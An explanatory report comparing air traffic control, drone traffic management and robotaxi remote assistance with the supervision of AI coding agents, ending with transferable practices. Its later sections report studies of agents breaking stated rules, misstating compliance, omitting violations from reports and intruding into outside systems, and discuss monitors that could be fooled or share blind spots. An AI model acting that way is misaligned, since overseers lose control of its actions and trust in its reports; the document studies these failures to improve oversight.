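Under the FAA's design for low-altitude drones, called unmanned aircraft system (UAS) traffic management, the companies that fly the drones keep them apart, rather than air traffic controllers. They do this through software services that exchange their flight plans.

Before a flight, the operator states which block of air the drone will use and when, and software compares this with the plans that other operators have shared. This step is called strategic deconfliction. Two plans conflict only if they overlap in area, height and time. Suppose one delivery drone will use a stretch of air above a river from 2:00 to 2:06, and another company wants to cross the same stretch at the same height from 2:04 to 2:10. Before takeoff, the second company can delay its flight by three minutes or choose a greater height.

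During the flight, the software checks that each drone is keeping to its plan, a step called conformance monitoring. If a headwind holds the first drone over the river until 2:09, the second operator gets a warning. Drone Industry Review's *The Part 108 Transition Begins* (2025) reports that the rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 relies on both steps, which FAA-regulated data companies would provide.

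An air traffic controller's usual methods would not work for small drones over a city. Nobody on board can read back a clearance or look out for other traffic, and radar may not detect a small drone near the ground. Two hundred drones also form 19,900 pairs to check for conflicts, which software can do in a moment but the staff of a control room could not.

The design removes the controller, the radio and the handover, but separation is still easy to check because people agree in advance what counts as a conflict, and a computer can find one without knowing what either drone is carrying. The design also bounds space more strictly than a sector does, since each flight has its own block of air for a few minutes.

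Sharing flight plans works only for aircraft whose operators take part. A crop duster or a medical helicopter may fly at the same height without having shared one. The proposal would normally give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists the exceptions, including crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, those taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and flights over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the comments the FAA received in the first round were about right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (BVLOS means beyond visual line of sight). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

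### One person, several drones

In the United States, nobody may act as the pilot in command or visual observer for more than one small commercial drone at a time (14 CFR 107.35), even if software keeps the drones apart.

An operator can ask the FAA for a waiver by describing the planned flights and explaining how it will keep them safe without following the rule. If the FAA agrees, it attaches conditions. Companies that fly hundreds of drones in light shows use these waivers. Waivers suit occasional events better than a delivery business that wants to add cities every month. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) includes a waiver process improved with AI on its timeline, which might shorten the wait, but the FAA would still judge one applicant at a time.

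In its 2022 study for the FAA, ASSURE wrote 38 scenarios of unexpected events in a delivery fleet and grouped the possible protections into nine classes. Its researchers listed workload, attention and situational awareness as critical for the person in charge, but could not say which matters most. They had dropped a planned simulation with human participants and expanded their computer modelling instead. They concluded that the FAA had more questions to resolve before it could write substantial rules for one person in charge of many drones.

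The proposed rule, Part 108, covers routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a separate route alongside the existing rules that would spare qualified operators from seeking a waiver for each mission. The rule would give the company many duties. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists training programmes, detailed records, cybersecurity and making sure that staff are qualified and fit for duty.

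The rule is late. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, but the FAA had not published one by June 2025, when an executive order gave it 240 days to issue a final rule. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 but missed the order's deadline of 1 February 2026. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a long government shutdown and the decision in January 2026 to reopen the comments. The final text went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review shortly before 7 December 2026, Congress's deadline for a final rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, has said the final rule will be very close to the proposal.

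The drone system is therefore mostly a proposal. Its logic is sound, but nobody has run it at full scale under a final US rule, so it can't yet show how often plans fail or how many people a large fleet needs.

### Cars that ask for advice

Driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several cities. They cannot avoid conflicts by planning routes in advance, as drones can, because they share the road with cyclists, pedestrians and drivers who file no plans. Each car has to avoid collisions by itself, and people help remotely when it encounters something it cannot interpret.

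Aurora runs driverless trucks with what the industry calls remote assistance. Under the definition it follows, a remote person may give information or advice but may not drive, and the vehicle's software alone decides how to carry out a suggestion safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora designs its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers their request.

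At Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, a car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a request to a pool of assistants, and software assigns it to someone who is free and certified for that kind of question. Questions range from simple ones, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, to hard ones, such as how to get around an obstacle. The assistant usually answers within seconds, then returns to the pool to take another car's request. Until then, the first car keeps driving or waiting under its own control, and it can reject the advice. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey says that cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant replies.

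Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though some cars are parked or charging at any moment.

Waymo has 43 cars for each assistant, but its assistants do not watch the cars continuously the way an air traffic controller watches aircraft. In a letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cited the rules for aircraft dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow each flight. Waymo rejected the comparison because dispatchers monitor a flight throughout, while its assistants see a car only when it requests help. Its staffing therefore depends on how often cars request help, which need not grow in proportion to the fleet.

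Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the small number of people on duty as important evidence about whether the service can grow. If the figures are accurate, people can't secretly be doing most of the driving. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride, and the average ride covers more miles than anyone could drive in that time.

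Remote assistants could still be needed at critical moments, and the figures don't show how often. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to say how often their assistants step in. Waymo also declined to give its official ratio of assistants to cars. It calls the rate of requests a trade secret, but says the rate per mile has fallen materially.

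Markey's report also criticises Waymo for placing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences. Waymo replies that it trains them on US road rules and sends the hardest cases to a team in the United States. The report adds that the median one-way delay for messages is 250 milliseconds for assistants in the Philippines, compared with 150 for those in the US. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about four feet in that extra tenth of a second, but much further in the seconds an assistant needs to answer, so it has to be safe during the wait wherever the assistant is. The delay would matter more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

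Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate these practices. No federal standard sets a maximum delay or the qualifications an assistant needs, whereas controllers and pilots follow national rules on training and procedures.

The companies have still kept many of the protections controllers have. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts but must leave their desks during breaks, and they can report fatigue without punishment. Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months and takes those who make mistakes off live work for retraining. A tired assistant can log out, and the software sends the next request to someone else, whereas a controller with aircraft in the sector can't leave until a colleague takes over.

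### A wrong answer and a late one

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the pool a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) notes that six vehicles passed the bus in all, so human drivers made the same mistake.

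The assistant got an easy question wrong. Markey's report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US licence or was looking at outdated pictures, but neither explanation fits well, because the assistant was in Michigan and the car had already stopped.

The report has better grounds for doubting that the cars ignore bad advice. Waymo has shown a car that didn't immediately follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car could check that suggestion because it could see the cyclist. It couldn't check the answer about the bus, because it had asked for information it didn't have. A pilot who refuses an unsafe altitude usually knows something the controller doesn't. The car could also refuse advice, but here it lacked the information it needed to do so.

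The local school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year. In November, federal regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 also showed that a surge of requests can overload the pool of assistants. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the surge created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. According to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance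 lost 40 minutes.

The pool of assistants is large enough only while cars request help at different times. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, which may be plenty on a normal day. But if 1,000 cars request help at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, possibly while blocking a junction.

Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving one car before another, which is hard when the software and the assistants treat every car as a separate case. An air traffic controller would have seen all of them on one display. Waymo's design left out this shared view because each car normally copes alone, so it was missing on the day the cars needed help.

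Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, has kept a version of the controller's power to refuse traffic. It monitors how busy its assistants are and can offer fewer cars, move requests to another centre or call in more people. That power matters more as fleets grow. Citing unnamed sources, Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 assistants on duty, or fewer if the cars ask for help less often.

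### Which design suits a fleet of agents

Remote assistance is closer than air traffic control to what developers with several agents already do. Amelia's agent stopped to ask what to do with a bad record, and continued once she answered. She didn't have to watch it the rest of the time. The best argument for copying the design is that it has worked outside a laboratory, for hundreds of thousands of rides a week, with a small staff who attend to a vehicle only when it asks for help. It also suggests putting effort into making agents better at knowing when to ask.

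The argument against relying on vehicles to ask for help is that nobody is watching the one that should have asked and didn't. A Waymo car that never asks still has to avoid collisions, and anyone on the street can see it fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website didn't ask anyone, and their failures stayed hidden for days or weeks. A company that relied only on its agents' questions would not have found out about either break-in.

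A pool of assistants also works because any trained driver can recognise a school bus without knowing where the passenger is going. Nobody in a general pool could tell Amelia's agent whether to skip a bad record, because the answer depends on who uses the import program and why. A pool would suit agents that all do one kind of work under written rules, such as checking refund claims. For varied work, the person who answers has to know the project, so one supervisor can again handle only three or four agents.

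The drone design solves a different problem, agents interfering with one another. Before it starts, an agent could declare which files it will change, and software could then apply the kind of locks that Yang and colleagues discuss. This locking would need no human attention while the agents run, however many there are.

But a drone's route is known before it takes off, while an agent often learns which files it needs to change only as it works. An agent that has declared three files may find that the fault is in a fourth, which another agent is editing. If it declares half the program as a precaution, the other agents have little left to do. A supervisor can have agents declare their files in advance when the tasks are clearly separate, such as a page layout and an import program, but this helps little when the tasks overlap.

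Drones and driverless cars also each do one kind of task in physical space. A drone occupies one place at a time, and a car in trouble can usually pull over. But an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had carried on, and the supervisor it asks for help may have no safe answer. Neither supervision design shows how to judge the quality of finished work, since it is clear when a ride or delivery is complete.

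For a fleet of coding agents, remote assistance is the better model for the supervisor's work, and the drone design is the better model for the software. A developer could combine them by having agents declare which files they will edit, so they don't interfere with each other, and ask a person when they need help. Neither method would catch an agent that stays within its declared files, asks no questions and builds the wrong feature.

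## Which air traffic control practices carry over, and on what conditions

Waymo and Aurora did away with the controller but kept some of the rules that protect controllers, such as regular breaks. A company that runs AI agents can also borrow individual practices without accepting the whole analogy. Whether a practice will work depends on what makes it work in aviation. Practices often rely on one of the four disputed features (a responsible pilot, similar tasks, measurable safety and a bounded space), but some need none of them.

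### A cap on simultaneous load

In air traffic control, the cap is the Monitor Alert Parameter, a warning level that the FAA sets for each sector. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* makes controllers, their managers and the traffic management unit jointly responsible for acting on the warning. Traffic can exceed the cap, but several people have to consider the excess before it arrives.

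The number of aircraft is a useful measure because aircraft are roughly alike. Agents vary more, and one agent may start many others. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) reports that Claude Code started an average of 31 sub-agents on the hard tasks of one programming benchmark, with about 14 working at once at peak. On easy tasks it started about 11, with a peak of eight. Codex often started fewer. A supervisor who keeps to a cap of three agents could therefore have anywhere from three to more than 40 at work, counting sub-agents.

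Existing habits are no better as a guide. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Codex users never had two agents working at once in the week studied, and most of the others never had more than two. In one group of heavier users, 28.6% reached five or more.

If a company caps the number of agents per supervisor by asking supervisors what feels manageable, the cap will depend on their screens. In the trial of ParallelPilot, Long and colleagues asked developers how many agents they would be comfortable supervising in future. The average was 2.6 without the dashboard and 4.0 with it. The trial didn't require the developers to review or merge any code, so a cap based on their answers would have risen by about half with no evidence that anyone could check more work.

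A cap carries over if the company sets it in a better unit, the supervisor's time. A team could record for a few weeks how many minutes each kind of task takes to answer and check, then cap the minutes of this work each supervisor gets per hour. The team would first have to decide what checking involves, such as reading every changed line of payment code, because otherwise a busy supervisor could stay under the cap by skimming. It would also have to measure again whenever it changed the model behind its agents.

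### Holding back new work

A congestion warning is most useful while someone can still keep traffic out of the sector. Gilbo, Smith and McKinney (2014), in *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*, describe how the FAA's system raised an alert for any 15-minute interval in which predicted demand exceeded the sector's alert threshold. Traffic managers, who plan flows across many sectors rather than direct individual aircraft, can then delay departures or reroute flights.

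The FAA is now trying to make such adjustments much earlier. On 21 September 2026 it launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), starting at three airports serving Washington, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Airlines and the FAA often plan with different data, and conflicts between their plans may not become apparent until flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. SMART combines airline schedules with weather, airport capacity and other limits to predict congestion, and recommends small changes to schedules and routes before aircraft depart. Officials hope to predict conditions up to six months ahead, according to FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

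SMART leaves separation to controllers. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix* that the tool is for traffic managers, who decide whether to take each recommendation. Dave Riley, a retired controller, calls it a step in the right direction but doubts it will do much about the controller shortage. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing or testing the tool and can't speak to the effect on its members. After only a few weeks, there are no results to judge SMART by.

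The division of labour suits agents well, whatever SMART achieves. Someone who sees the whole queue decides which tasks start and when, so the supervisors checking the work never receive more than they can handle. Holding back a task is also less disruptive than holding a flight.

Holding back new work carries over on three conditions. Someone has to control everything that enters the system, which a company can arrange by making every task start from one queue. The queue also has to limit sub-agents, because an agent, unlike an aircraft, can multiply after it starts. Forecasts will be rougher than in aviation, where flights follow filed plans, so the queue should leave some of each supervisor's time free.

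### Briefing at handover

Air traffic continues while one controller relieves another, so the FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) sets out the briefing step by step. In the version for flight service stations, which advise pilots, the FAA tells both people not to rush, and the one leaving stays to check that nothing was overlooked. A recent change requires controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing (FAA's *Explanation of Changes*). In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a controller describes also gauging the mood of the radar room before a shift, for example by noticing whether colleagues are leaning back or hunched over their scopes.

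Air traffic controllers can use one checklist for every shift because traffic is much the same from day to day and the display already shows most of it. With agents, the screen leaves out much of what matters, including what the supervisor has told each agent since it started and why the agent chose its approach. Even supervisors have trouble keeping track, and 15 of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' trial reported before it began that they had difficulty reconstructing their agents' decisions.

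Seven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed kept written logs for this reason. One gave each new session the specification, the previous state, the plan and the work already done. These logs helped developers return to their own work, but the researchers didn't test whether a colleague could use them to take over the work.

A briefing carries over if the checklist changes. For each agent, it should cover the goal, the limits, any unanswered questions and any irreversible steps. The record should come from the log of tool calls, because an agent's own summary may leave out a mistake. The supervisor can pause the agents during the briefing, so there is less reason to rush.

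### Readback

A readback checks only what the pilot heard. The controller relies on the pilot's duties and on radar to know that the pilot will comply.

A readback could catch some of the ways agents misunderstand instructions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that grasp the main request but drop words such as "except" and "only if". For example, a supervisor might tell an agent to delete all test accounts except those opened this month. If the agent's restatement leaves out the exception, the supervisor can correct it before the agent deletes anything. The supervisor has to ask for the restatement, since *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents seldom ask for clarification when the limits of a task are unclear.

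An agent can repeat an instruction correctly and still not follow it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told models to open files one at a time rather than process them in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions, then took the shortcut every time. Nine people who read only the text couldn't identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied, but the tool log recorded what each model had done. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from zero to 75%. These models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

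A test of newer models gives some reason to doubt that they are much better. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks in simulated organisations that they could not finish without breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures on a payment. The user had left and nobody could grant an exception, so the right course was to stop and report. When the rule was in an internal document and the software urged the agent to keep going, agents broke it in 43.6% of runs. In 89% of a sample of these violations, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

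The same agents broke the rule in only 8.5% of runs when the user put it in the instruction. Supervisors should therefore state an important rule in the task itself, even if the agent will also read it in a document. The choice of model matters too, because the rate of breaking rules stated in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. None of these tasks could be completed without breaking a rule, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work.

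Asking for reasons may do more than asking for a repetition. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on three additional impossible tasks and varied how the user replied at each checkpoint. Agents broke a rule in 65.3% of runs when the user told them to handle it and expressed trust, but still did so in 41.7% when the user asked whether they were confident in what they had just done, and why. Telling agents to keep notes on the basis for each decision also reduced rule-breaking on average, although one model wrote the notes every time and broke the rules as often as it did without them.

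A readback at the start of a long task may also become less effective as the task goes on. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents built browser games over runs that lasted hours. They kept to the goal at least 96% of the time, better than the other studies might suggest, but drifted from their own plans near the end. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter.

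Readback carries over if the supervisor treats it only as a check on understanding. The supervisor has to compare the readback with the tool log to see whether the agent complied. Where a violation would do serious harm, the supervisor should take away the agent's ability to commit it.

### Independent safety nets

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) explains why backups help. Controllers lose the radar picture if the antenna, the computer, the display or their own attention fails. But the computer has a backup, so computing stops only if both machines fail. The backup adds much less protection if the same fault can stop both.

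An AI program that monitors agents may miss more of their mistakes if it runs on the same model as they do. Suppose agents make 50 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor missed one mistake in ten in tests on other agents. At that rate, five mistakes would get past it. But if it runs on the same model as these agents and misses half of their mistakes, 25 would get past it.

Adding monitors helps less than their number suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI models judged which of two answers was better. A group of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For ten combinations of small open models and prompts, *ρ* was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different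 companies, *ρ* was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Combining those and other leading models with weaker open ones raised the figure to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so the added independence didn't improve accuracy. Using a different kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically for judging made many of the same errors as language models. Both studies tested judges on finished answers, so a monitor that watches an agent's actions might do better or worse.

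An independent monitor would need evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the state of the database, and the agent would have to be unable to alter or persuade the monitor. The simplest such monitor is a program that refuses to delete any record under a legal hold. It doesn't use a language model, so it can't share a language model's blind spots, and like a conflict alert, it checks for one event that people defined in advance.

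A monitor that judges whether work is good can't be that simple, so the company has to measure what the monitor misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for measuring missed errors as well as agreement with people. The company could plant known mistakes in agents' work and count how many get through. It would have to repeat the test for each agent, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rate on one agent may not hold for another. It would also have to repeat the test for each new version of an agent, because an update changes what an unchanged judge has to assess (*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 2026). *Transport-Safe Evaluation* recommends that people also audit a random sample.

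Safety nets carry over unchanged only for events that a simple program can detect. An AI monitor is an extra reviewer, and a company shouldn't count it as a safety net before measuring how often the monitor and the agent fail together.

### Rest and rotation

US controllers have legal limits on how long they can be on duty, and must have 10 or 12 hours off between certain shifts. The need for these limits depends only on people getting tired, not on any of the four features. The National Research Council lists noticing rare and unexpected events and holding information in working memory as controllers' weak points. Supervisors of agents need both abilities, so the case for rest is at least as strong for them.

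Rest is easier to arrange for agent supervisors than for controllers, because a supervisor can pause agents that work in a sandbox. But rotation requires a colleague who knows the project, whereas a relief controller already knows the sector. Schwab's daily window avoids part of this problem, because high-risk work can wait until the next window. Nobody has shown how long a supervisor's shift should be. Rest rules also can't make up for missing staff. The FAA is thousands of controllers short, and many controllers have to work overtime.

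### Licensing for a sector

Controllers qualify for specific positions and must keep working them to stay current. The rules are detailed, and an FAA (2026) change, for example, lets a trainee stay current as a radar controller's assistant while training as a radar controller.

A controller's licence for a particular sector is useful because the sector's edges, routes and traffic change slowly, and because examiners know what safe controlling looks like. It therefore depends on bounded space, similar tasks and measurable safety. Supervisors of AI agents have none of these to the same degree. Agents may rewrite a large part of a program in a month, and a company may replace the model behind them overnight. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, predicts that even controllers would need new skills if their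 work changed from controlling to monitoring.

Licensing the agents looks more promising. Carvell and colleagues could test AI controllers, and retest one after its developers revised it, because a syllabus for trainee controllers already existed. A company could write a similar syllabus for one narrow job, such as checking refund claims, and repeat the test before each change of model.

Licensing does not carry over to supervisors of mixed work. A company can still decide who may approve changes to each system based on who has worked on it, but that certifies knowledge of the system, not skill at supervising agents.

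### Protected incident reporting

US pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, whose analysts remove names before a report enters the database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections give people a reason to describe mistakes they would otherwise hide, so others can learn from events that harmed nobody. Gaube and colleagues add that air traffic organisations log AI tool errors even when they never lead to an incident.

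Incident reporting works best when a responsible person saw what happened and has something to lose. That is true of a person supervising AI agents, so air traffic control's promise not to punish honest reports carries over directly. A developer who approved a bad change at five o'clock because nine more were waiting for review can say so, and the company learns that its cap on each supervisor's workload is too high.

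The promise doesn't motivate agents. In the workplace experiment by Lee and colleagues, agents that broke a rule often didn't mention it in their final reports. A company therefore also needs automatic logs that agents can't edit. It needs a way to tell outsiders quickly too, because the supervisor may be the only person who knows that an agent has entered somebody else's system.

| Practice | What it relies on in aviation | Present with agents? | Verdict | Condition |
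|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on load | Similar tasks | No | Carries over if changed | Count minutes of checking, not agents |
| Holding back new work | A space with an edge | Yes, if the company builds one | Carries over | One queue for all tasks, and a limit on sub-agents |
| Briefing at handover | Similar tasks, and a display that shows most of the traffic | Partly | Carries over if changed | A checklist for each agent, drawn from tool logs |
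| Readback | A responsible pilot | No | Carries over if changed | Use it to check understanding, and check compliance separately |
| Independent safety nets | Measurable safety | For some events | Carries over if changed | Simple programs for defined events, and tested monitors for the rest |
| Rest and rotation | People tire | Yes | Carries over | Pause the agents, or have a colleague who knows the project |
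| Licensing for a sector | Bounded space, similar tasks and measurable safety | No | Does not carry over | None for mixed work |
| Protected reporting | A person with something to lose | Yes, the supervisor | Carries over | Automatic logs for what the agents did |

### Five supervisors and thirty agents

Suppose a software company has five supervisors and wants to run thirty agents. Eighteen agents do routine migrations and each need 5% of a supervisor's time. Eight build ordinary features and need 20% each, and four fix hard bugs and need 40% each (these percentages are invented). Together the agents need 4.1 hours of attention every hour, but five supervisors who are busy 70% of the time can provide only 3.5.

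The company first copies the way a control room is organized. It divides its software into five sectors, gives each to one supervisor, and sets a cap of six agents per sector. All four hard bugs and two of the features happen to be in the payments sector. The website sector has the other six features, and each of the remaining sectors has six migrations.

No alarm sounds, because every supervisor has exactly six agents. But the payments agents need twice as much time as their supervisor has, so half of their requests go unanswered or each one gets half the attention it needs. Meanwhile, three other supervisors are busy less than a third of the time. In a real control room, a manager could split the busy sector between two controllers, but here a second supervisor would have to learn the payments system first.

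The company then keeps only the practices that survive. It caps each supervisor at 42 minutes of attention an hour, and leaves one hard bug and one feature in the queue. If at least three of the five know the payments system, the work divides evenly:

| Supervisor | Copied control room | Load | Surviving practices | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 bugs, 2 features | 200% | 1 bug, 1 feature, 2 migrations | 70% |
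| B | 6 features | 120% | 1 bug, 1 feature, 2 migrations | 70% |
| C | 6 migrations | 30% | 1 bug, 1 feature, 2 migrations | 70% |
| D | 6 migrations | 30% | 2 features, 6 migrations | 70% |
| E | 6 migrations | 30% | 2 features, 6 migrations | 70% |

The company now runs 28 agents, and its five supervisors together give 3.5 hours of attention an hour. In the control room copied from air traffic control, they could give at most 2.9, because supervisors A and B were fully occupied while the other three had too little to do.

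Auditing takes some of that time. The 28 agents produce about 50 requests or results an hour. If a colleague spends ten minutes on one in twenty of them, chosen at random, auditing takes about 25 minutes an hour, roughly as long as a hard bug takes. A second bug then has to wait, so the company runs 27 agents instead of 28.

The two arrangements also handle rules differently. Suppose four of the agents can't finish their tasks without deleting records under a legal hold. In the copied control room, the rule against deleting them is in a manual, and each agent repeats it correctly. At the average rate in *Unfinished-Bench*, and if the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one deletes the records anyway is about 90%. If the supervisors put the rule in each instruction, the chance falls to about 30%. If the database blocks deletion of held records, and the agents can't change that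 setting, the chance is close to zero.

When supervisors take a half-hour break in every two hours, their agents work until they need an answer and then wait. This reduces the agents' output by at most a quarter.

The plan fails if only supervisor A knows the payments system. A can take one hard bug at a time, while the other three bugs and a payments feature wait in the queue. The company runs 26 agents, and its supervisors provide only 2.7 hours of attention an hour, less than in the control room it copied. The other four supervisors have spare time for auditing, but they can't use it on payments until somebody teaches them the system.
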